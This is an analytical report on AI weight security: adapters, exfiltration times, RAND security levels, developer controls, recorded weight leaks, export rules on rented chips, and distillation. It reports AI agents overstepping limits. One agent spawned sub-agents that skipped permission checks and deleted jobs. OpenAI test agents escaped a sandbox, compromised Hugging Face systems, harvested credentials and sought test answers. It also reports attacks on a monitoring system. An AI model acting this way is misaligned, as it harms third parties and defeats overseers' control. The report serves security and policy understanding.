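Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, producing a checkpoint as large as the original that retains nearly everything the base model learned. A leak of that checkpoint is as serious as a leak of the base model, and may be worse if the fine-tuning made the model more willing to help with dangerous work. Claude Gov, for example, refuses fewer national security requests than the ordinary version.

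An adapter records only the change. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainer leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. A model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these matrices, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The width of B, which equals the height of A, is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be.

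Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank is 16. W then contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million numbers. B and A contain 4,096 × 16 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8 per cent of the number in W. At the same rank, the adapter's share falls as the matrix grows, to 0.2 per cent for a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns.

The adapter matrices B and A are useless without the base weights W, but a developer can add the adapter's correction to W and save the result, usually to make the model simpler to run. The saved file is a full checkpoint and needs the same protection as the base model.

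When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API or a cloud service, the company that runs the service normally keeps the fine-tuned weights. The customer supplies the training data and can query the new version, but does not receive a copy of the base model. A leak could harm both the company and the customer, since the weights may also reveal some of the customer's data.

As of February 2026, the most capable Anthropic model that customers had fine-tuned was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic did not think needed its stricter protections, so fine-tuning had not spread Anthropic's best models. The fine-tuned versions ran on Anthropic's own service and on Bedrock, and few people used them.

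Anyone may lawfully hold a copy of an open-weight model, subject to its licence, because the developer publishes the weights. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A company that broke such a condition would be misusing the model, but this would not be a leak, because Meta had already released the weights.

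Private fine-tuned versions of open models can still leak. The company that makes one often stores it on its own servers. A thief who takes only the adapter, the small set of weights added in fine-tuning, can download the base model for free, so a stolen adapter is far more useful if the base model is open than if it is closed.

### How long a copy takes to send

Weight files are large enough that the speed of a network connection matters. The time needed to send one is

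time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second.

The trillion-weight model's one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. The adapter in this table is 0.8 per cent of the full model's size.

| File | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| Adapter, about 8 gigabytes | 6 seconds | 1 hour 44 minutes |

Developers can use this difference to protect a model. When Anthropic introduced a stricter tier of protection called ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it had put preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the environments that hold weights. An unusually large outgoing flow may mean someone is copying the file, and a low limit gives security staff more time to notice and block it.

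A limit like this need not inconvenience customers much, because text takes up little space. Ten megabits is enough for about 1.25 million characters of English, or some 200,000 words, every second. Images and video need more. The limit is harder to apply when the developer has a good reason to move the whole file, such as opening a new data centre or delivering a model to a cloud partner. Those transfers need exceptions, and the safety of each exception depends on the person who approves it.

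Nine days of warning is also useful only if someone is watching. Traffic limits can't stop a person from leaving with a drive or a partner from misusing a copy it already has. They protect adapters poorly too, since someone could copy one out in less than two hours even at the limited speed.

### RAND's 2024 framework

Much of the vocabulary for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. The methods fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The categories include running unauthorised code, using stolen login details, getting physical access to machines, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting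 insiders.

The RAND study also set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional criminals looking for an easy target.
- Level 3: cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5: a state's top-priority operation against that particular developer.

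Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. This advice conflicts with selling AI, because a developer that wants more customers needs more servers, often from several cloud companies. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was becoming more exposed as it added computing capacity from providers whose security varied.

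RAND's levels are still a common yardstick, but developers rarely publish a score. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with some of the most advanced perhaps beginning work on level 4.

### What Anthropic says it has reached

In February 2026 Anthropic described its protections as aimed at most attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically, and Anthropic said stopping these would take more investment than it had yet made. The protections are below level 4 on RAND's scale, and may not fully meet level 3 because that level includes insiders.

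Anthropic listed ten main controls. A second employee must approve any request for access to weights, and staff devices run only approved software. People with special rights in its cloud systems have to log in again every hour. Other controls prevent weights from being stored outside the company's security perimeter and reject requests from unapproved networks, even with genuine login details. These are sensible measures against a thief with a stolen password, but would be less effective against two employees working together.

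Anthropic's August 2026 risk report again listed ten controls, and the company removed caveats about six of them from the public version, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods, and said no leading developer could currently stop them. It also expected weight theft to become more attractive as it made distillation and anonymous use harder.

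In between, Anthropic had reorganised much of its work around security. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Those changes follow RAND's advice on access, but Anthropic did not say how many accounts still had standing access.

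Isolated networks, the most secure arrangement, are still at an early stage. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had prototyped its main systems under extreme security practices, though with less work on physical security, and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it set July 1, 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of its systems. It also added goals for physical security because it is now building its own data centres.

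In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's standard of security and alignment was not high enough to train its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. But Anthropic has not promised to reach RAND's level 4 by itself. Its policy now recommends that level for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

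### What outside reviewers have checked

Outsiders have published little evidence on whether these protections work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions and did not assess the risk of theft. The review relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

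A METR employee tested a related defence over three weeks in February and March 2026 by attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on its computers. ai.rud.is reported that the tests exposed several new vulnerabilities, some of which now have fixes.

These agents matter for custody because they can work on the same systems as staff. In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agents, and the deletion alerted staff. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that had copied files instead of deleting jobs might have been harder to notice.

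Later reviews may go further. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. That access need not include the weights, which Anthropic also restricts for its own employees. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

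## What the recorded leaks of model weights show

Between 2022 and 2024, people posted the weights of at least three AI models online without the developer's permission, and probably those of a fourth. None of the four was a closed frontier model. As of early December 2026, no developer, court or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

| Date | Item | Holder it came from | Who took it | Published or kept | Evidence |
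|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, an image generator, before its release | Unknown | Unknown | Published | Weak: a single report |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image generator | Anlatan, which owns NovelAI | Apparently an outsider | Published | Strong on the loss, moderate on the outsider |
| March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | Probably an approved researcher | Probably the same researcher | Published | Strong on the loss, moderate on the researcher |
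| January 2024 | Mistral's Miqu | A customer of Mistral | The customer's employee | Published | Strong on the loss, fairly strong on the employee |

The table is probably incomplete, because when an open model leaks a few days before its release, the leak does little harm and few people write about it.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept the weights of their latest models private, but Meta let selected researchers download LLaMA's. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved them case by case. On March 3, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies soon spread by torrent, a method in which users send pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. One person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

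The leaked files were genuine. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, the AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared them with the version Meta had distributed and found them identical. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted by the Reuters reporter Nellis, it said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers.

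It is less certain who leaked the model. Futurism inferred that it was most likely someone with early access. Meta's remark fits that explanation, but it could also mean that someone lied on the application form or used a download link meant for another person. It might also refer to people who downloaded the torrent afterwards, in which case it is not evidence about the source. The leak would count as misuse by an authorised holder if the source was an approved researcher or an applicant who lied, who counts as an authorised holder for the same reason that a front company does. It would count as theft only if the source used someone else's link without permission.

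Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the leaked model, which Meta could use to trace the source. This is hard to reconcile with Di Ferrante's comparison, because weights identical to the official ones would not contain a unique identifier. If there was one, it was probably in another file that came with the weights. The magazine found no sign that Meta had acted on the identifier, and the torrent was still available several days later.

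In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was available without restraint (US Senate, 2023). The next month, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### Miqu, 2024

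In late January 2024, a language model called Miqu-1-70B appeared online with no named author. After links spread on 4chan, users found that in most tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model the French company Mistral had published. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, The Decoder reported. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models without announcement, while others blamed an employee or a customer.

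In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The model was an old one that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few customers.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had stored each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte. Quantising usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. It also makes a leak easier, because the smaller file takes less time to send and the model runs on cheaper hardware.

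Mensch wrote that the copy was also watermarked, meaning it contained a hidden mark that would let its owner recognise it. If Mistral gave each customer a different watermark, it could have used the leaked file to work out which customer to ask.

This is the best-attributed of the four leaks, although the attribution comes from a company that had a reason to blame someone else's employee instead of its own. However, Mensch also admitted that a model people were comparing with GPT-4 was built on Meta's work, and he had little reason to invent that.

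Mistral's customers could leak the model because they had the file, unlike Anthropic's early-access customers, who can normally only send queries.

### NovelAI, 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. It launched its image generator, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, on October 3, 2022. Within days the model's files and the company's source code were circulating online. NovelAI attributed the leak to a break-in at the online repositories where its programmers kept their code.

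The clearest surviving record is a legal notice that Anlatan sent on November 30, 2022, published by GitHub (2022). Anlatan said that a user was distributing its "model and development code" and that it had caught the same user once before. The original code was in a private repository that the user had no permission to open. By then GitHub hosted at least 23 other copies of the user's repository, and Anlatan listed each for removal.

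Anlatan also complained to Google that month about leaked checkpoint files on Google Drive, which confirms that NovelAI lost weights as well as code. A user quoted the complaint in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The same user accused the publisher of Anything V3, another image model, of copyright infringement. Hobbyists often make new image models by averaging the weights of old ones. If that happened here, part of NovelAI's work survives in a file with a different name, and a search for exact copies of the original would not find it. The accusation comes from an anonymous poster, so it is much weaker evidence than Anlatan's notices.

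These notices concern people who passed the files on and do not identify who first took them, so the claim that an outsider stole them depends on the company's own account. An employee or contractor with access could have caused the same leak.

There is even less evidence about the leak of Stable Diffusion itself. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to August 17, 2022, and cites one report that the model had leaked on 4chan before its release date. The entry links five organisations to the model's development, and people at any of them might have had a copy. The developers were about to publish the weights, so the leak gave users access only slightly early.

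Both leaks came before LLaMA's. NovelAI's weights leaked five months earlier, and the company had never released them. Futurism nevertheless called the LLaMA leak probably the first time anyone had shared a proprietary AI before its official release.

### Insiders and mistakes

In several other cases, someone took or exposed valuable material from an AI company or a platform that hosts models, but nobody has reported a loss of weights.

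| Date | Organisation | Who was responsible | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | An employee | More than 2,000 pages of confidential documents |
| 2024 | Hugging Face | Outsiders | Possibly login secrets |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Staff, by mistake | About 500,000 lines of source code |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors at data-labelling companies | The ability to query Mythos Preview |
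| May 2026 | Mistral | A hacking group | 450 repositories of code and training data |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | AI agents that OpenAI was testing | Internal datasets, credentials, and private code and data |
| July 2026 | Suno | A hacker | Source code and customer data |

The Google employee was Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired in 2019. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he removed the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He stayed at Google until around the end of 2023. The documents covered AI chip technology, which he wanted for a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

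On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He faced up to 15 years in prison on each espionage count and up to 10 on each theft count. On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

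Ding's case shows that an insider at a leading developer could take secrets over many months. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because documents are much smaller. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 100,000 times larger. A limit on outgoing traffic could therefore slow down a thief copying the model without affecting one copying documents.

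CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* attributes the leak of Anthropic's source code to human error during a software update, which exposed about 2,000 internal files connected with the company's Claude agent. People copied the files to GitHub too quickly for Anthropic's takedown requests to contain them. No developer is known to have published its weights this way, but one could. Such a leak would most closely resemble misuse by an authorised holder, though it would be unintentional.

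### Break-ins at developers and hosting platforms

According to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), a group called TeamPCP threatened to publish Mistral's repositories if nobody bought them. Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit, a package of tools for programmers, and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. The OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) reports that a hacker's break-in at Suno revealed that the company had trained its music generator on millions of songs and lyrics copied from other websites. Both OECD entries are AI-generated summaries of news coverage, so their details call for some caution. Neither mentions weights, but a short summary could easily leave them out.

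Hugging Face is a more worrying target than any single small developer, since many organisations store private models and datasets there. In 2024 it suspected that intruders had accessed some secrets belonging to Spaces, the applications its users host on the site. Such secrets can include tokens, which work like passwords and may give access to private models. Dataconomy (2024) reported that the company revoked the compromised tokens and notified their owners by email.

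The break-in of July 2026 was larger, and the attackers were AI agents. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no general internet access. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their test.

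According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code when it processed the data. They then gained control of the machine, collected credentials for other systems, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, but this does not show whether they copied private ones. MLex's *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* later described an unauthorised download of private code and data from the platform, some of which ended up on public sites. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautioned that the lack of bulk copying in the logs investigators reviewed does not prove that nothing was taken.

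In September 2026, US security agencies said that six Chinese companies had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This was the nearest thing that year to an official accusation that a frontier model's weights had leaked, but distillation does not require a model's weights.

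### Misuse or theft?

Two of the four weight leaks were probably misuse by an authorised holder (LLaMA and Miqu), and one was probably theft (NovelAI). The Stable Diffusion leak could have been either. None involved unauthorised production. The cases therefore support the narrower prediction, that authorised parties let out more than outsiders take (M > T), by two to one. Classifying one case differently could produce a tie or reverse the result.

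By contrast, outsiders were responsible for most of the seven cases without a known loss of weights. Four were clearly the work of outsiders, and the contractors who queried Mythos Preview also count as outsiders because they had no permission to use the model. Of the other two cases, one was a deliberate act by an insider, Ding, and one was a mistake. These cases involve different kinds of material and cannot simply be added to the weight leaks, but they make it hard to argue that AI companies have little to fear from outsiders.

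The difference probably depends largely on who had the files. Meta and Mistral gave copies of LLaMA and Miqu to people outside the companies, who could then leak them. NovelAI sold access to its model but kept the weights, as developers of closed frontier models do, and its leak was apparently a break-in. If that pattern holds, we can learn more from the two misuse cases about how some developers shared models in 2023 and 2024 than about where a closed model would leak from. But one break-in at a small company is a poor basis for predicting what will happen at a large one.

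Fine-tuned and retrained models are also prominent among the few recorded leaks. NovelAI's generator and Miqu were both private versions of models whose original weights were public. Their developers' further training made them worth stealing, and the leaked files were complete models that users could run on their own.

### How the predictions did

The table applies the five predictions from small arms to the three better-documented leaks.

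| Prediction | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully made and held at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custody broke after the item left its maker | No | Probably | Yes |
| False papers or middlemen mattered more than force | No | Possibly, if someone lied to get approval | No |
| A state or large organisation knowingly took part | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Poor accounting hid the loss | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |

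The prediction that leaked weights have a lawful origin held in all three cases, but as with chips, we learn little from this. The prediction about custody was correct only where the developer had distributed the weights, so it may not hold for closed models.

Two patterns from small-arms diversion, the use of false papers and the use of middlemen, predicted chip leaks well but predicted leaks of model weights poorly. The employee who leaked Miqu needed neither, and the person who leaked LLaMA at most lied on one form.

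Miqu is the best test of the prediction about states and large organisations, because it was the strongest of the three models relative to its rivals at the time. Mensch said a single employee leaked it, which is some evidence against the prediction. But a state that stole a better model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so this test leaves out the most important cases.

The prediction about accounting, that outsiders notice a leak before the developer does, is difficult to judge because nobody has published the developers' internal logs. Outsiders discussed Miqu in public before Mistral confirmed where it came from, but the company may already have known. Published leaks are also bound to favour this prediction, because anyone can see a publicly posted file.

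### Leaks that nobody sees

The record's most serious weakness is that all four leakers published what they took. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner can discover it only by finding traces in its logs or coming across the copy elsewhere. A copy posted on 4chan is easy to come across, but a government or rival company that runs the model privately may never be found out.

Auth0, a company that makes login software, had this problem with its source code. According to CNCF's *Auth0 Code Repository Stolen*, a stranger told Auth0's owner, Okta, that they had a copy of code from 2020 and earlier. Okta investigated and found no unauthorised access to its systems, so it might never have learned of the loss if the stranger had said nothing.

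Intrusions that leave many traces are easier to find. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the OpenAI agents within days, and investigators had more than 17,000 recorded actions to work with. OpenAI was slower to realise that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An employee who copies one file with a valid login would leave far fewer traces than the agents did.

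Hidden leaks could easily change the score between misuse and theft. Let m be the number of hidden cases of misuse and t the number of hidden thefts, and leave out Stable Diffusion. Authorised parties then let out more than outsiders take only if

2 + m > 1 + t,

which is true only if hidden thefts do not outnumber hidden misuse. If Stable Diffusion was also misuse, the prediction could survive one more hidden theft than that, and if it was theft, one fewer. The visible cases therefore settle almost nothing, and the answer depends on numbers that nobody has.

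States probably take more weights than the record shows, because intelligence agencies rarely publish what they steal. Counting the missing cases would not necessarily add to T. An agency that breaks into a network commits theft, but one that recruits an employee with access obtains the weights through misuse. Insiders who act for themselves can be just as discreet, as Ding was for months. The record therefore undercounts people who keep the weights to themselves, whether or not they had authorized access.

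Some outsiders, by contrast, draw attention to themselves. TeamPCP had to announce its theft from Mistral in order to sell the files. So criminals who want money and activists who want publicity are probably better represented in the record than spies, and counting more break-ins by the first two groups would not help much in understanding what spies do.

The same bias limits what we can learn from the lack of any confirmed theft of closed frontier weights. Suppose that each such theft has a probability q of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that n thefts all stay hidden is

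(1 − q)ⁿ.

If there had been five thefts and each had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be only 3 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance that a theft becomes public, but it is probably low when the thief is a careful state agency. Even a developer that discovers a theft may tell only the government, since an announcement could alarm customers and alert the thief.

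The claim that authorised users are the main source of leaked weights is therefore much weaker than the similar claim about chips. It has some support for models that developers share with selected people, because two of the recorded leaks probably began with such models, but no confirmed leak supports it for closed frontier models.

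## Rented computing and distillation

A Chinese developer can train a model on restricted Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting time on chips in another country. It can also gain some of a closed model's skill without obtaining the weights, by training its own model on the closed model's answers. In both cases the chips or weights stay where their owner put them, but a party that someone wanted to exclude still benefits.

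The Small Arms Survey's 2008 definition of diversion covers cases where an authorised end user puts exported weapons to unauthorised uses. A data centre that imports chips under a licence and rents them out in breach of the licence's conditions fits this definition, but one with no conditions on whom it may serve does not, since no use is then unauthorised. Distillation fits worse, because no government authorised an export in the first place.

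The small-arms practice closest to renting chips is officers renting out their service rifles, but the officer has to hand over the rifle, while someone who rents chips can use them without ever taking physical possession.

### How a developer rents restricted chips

A company in Malaysia, for example, lawfully buys servers and installs them in its data centre. A Chinese developer rents some of the capacity. Its engineers connect over the internet, upload their code and training data, and start a training run that may last for weeks. When it finishes, they download the weights.

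Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about the growing risks of using South-east Asian computing, describes the usual compromise as training abroad and running the model at home. Running a model requires less powerful chips than training it. Under this arrangement, the renter has the trained model inside China, and an operator that later cancels the contract cannot take it back.

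Some of these contracts are large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. If each chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, INF Tech's chips were equivalent to nearly 6,000 H100s and Tencent's to about 37,500.

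The British company Nscale has about $3 billion in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. One deal would let Tencent use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia.

### What was legal before November 19, 2026

US export controls generally did not cover renting computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through a cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It also held that a company was not exporting software if foreigners could use it on a US server but could not download it. By the same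 reasoning, a foreign customer who only queries a closed model has not received an export.

Since November 2023, the US has required a licence for chip sales to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even outside China (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). A Chinese company that wanted its own servers in Malaysia therefore needed a US licence, while one that rented identical servers from a Malaysian owner usually did not.

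Renting could still involve evasion. According to Caijing, an arrangement would have broken US rules if a company on a US blacklist rented restricted computing without permission, a customer hid its real owner behind a shell company or false documents, or someone shipped the chips to China. Individual export rules could also restrict remote use. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the January 2026 policy on H200 chips for China required exporters to describe how the buyer would keep out prohibited remote users and to list intended remote customers in certain countries.

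### What needs a licence now

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the same requirement to Macau and to other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS will decide applications case by case.

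"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. For one chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer faster chips. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about three times the threshold even if each were only as fast as an H100.

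Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing one large service among several connected buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence once it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

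The table shows how the rules apply to some typical arrangements. In each one, nobody involved is on a blacklist unless otherwise noted.

| Arrangement | Before the rule | Since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Generally lawful | Needs a licence; a service that already existed has until February 17, 2027 to get one |
| The same company rents out 500 H100s | Generally lawful | Below the threshold, though sending new chips to Malaysia may need a licence anyway |
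| A Chinese company buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | Needed a licence | Needs a licence |
| A blacklisted company rents through a shell company | Evasion | Evasion |
| A Chinese developer rents chips in the United States | Generally lawful | Apparently unchanged |

The last row exists because the rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad. Tan points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it.

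The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. Large Chinese internet companies run such systems and train language models, and can use the same chips for both. To apply the exception, a data centre has to know both who its customer is and what the customer's programs are doing.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion. US companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. This part of the rule targets physical smuggling as much as renting.

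The legality of the earlier rentals is not entirely settled. Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies. If BIS acted on those assertions, it might treat some past rentals as violations, and operators would probably dispute that.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, but the two ends measure different things.

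The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted the chips that went to China or to companies that do not rent them out, leaving about 16 million, and then the chips that leading US developers use, leaving about 11 million. Further adjustments reduced this to 9 million. That figure is a ceiling, because Chinese customers would reach it only by renting every chip on the market.

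The lower figure comes from reported deals with Chinese customers. King thought the true amount was probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The figure could still be too low, because companies don't have to publish their contracts, or too high for now, because some contracts are for unfinished data centres.

If 670,000 is about right, Chinese companies rent roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. King also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that put rented computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of about 2.7 million for all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including smuggled and rented chips. On those figures, Chinese companies rent more than a third of the computing power they can use.

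ChinaTalk checked the total by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs, and got 2.8 million. The match gives the total only limited support, because the author described the second method as less precise and more reliant on guesswork.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Chinese-owned companies can also buy chips inside the United States, which involves no export. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, November 25, 2026) reports that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) identifies them as RiCloud AI and Aivres, and adds that the US government has not accused either of wrongdoing.

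RiCloud AI, based in San Jose, is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, which gives it priority access to chips and technical support. CBS traced RiCloud to a Chinese parent company, but Nvidia's public filings list RiCloud's purchases as domestic US sales, according to Faisal (2026) in *CBS Investigation*. Aivres took its present name after the US government blacklisted its parent company.

The law treats the transactions in the story differently. Selling chips to a Californian company for use in California is lawful, and renting those chips to a customer in China generally is too. But CBS also found that some of the chips were shipped to companies in South-east Asia that had leased or bought them. Whether such a shipment needed a licence depended on the recipient. The exporter had needed one since 2023 if the recipient had a Chinese parent.

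Epoch AI notes that Aivres and Nvidia reportedly supplied Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips. A supplier is not responsible for everything its customer does, and nobody has shown that those chips reached China. But the connection shows how a domestic sale could become the first step of a diversion without anyone lying to Nvidia about the buyer's location.

### How distillation works

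Distillation needs no hardware from the company whose model it imitates. Developers often use it on their own models, to make a small, cheap model behave like a large one. The large model is the teacher and the small one the student. When an outsider does the same thing to a closed model, the process is roughly this:

1. The outsider opens accounts with the developer or buys access from a reseller.
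2. Software sends the teacher many questions about a useful skill, such as fixing faulty code.
3. The outsider discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. The student trains on the questions and answers that remain.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that the teacher answered question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

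loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

A developer that distils its own model can also record the probability the teacher gave to every alternative token, so the student learns more from each answer. Customers of closed models usually get only the text, so an outsider needs more answers to teach a student the same amount.

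Distillation involves little data. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, 1/250 the size of a one-terabyte model. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow a thief who is copying weights, but they do little against distillation because the answers leave by the same route as every other customer's.

The student learns mainly from the teacher's answers, so if nobody asks about chemistry, it won't gain much of the teacher's knowledge of chemistry. The outsider also needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. Distillation is therefore most useful to companies that are already fairly close to the leaders.

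### The accusations against Chinese developers

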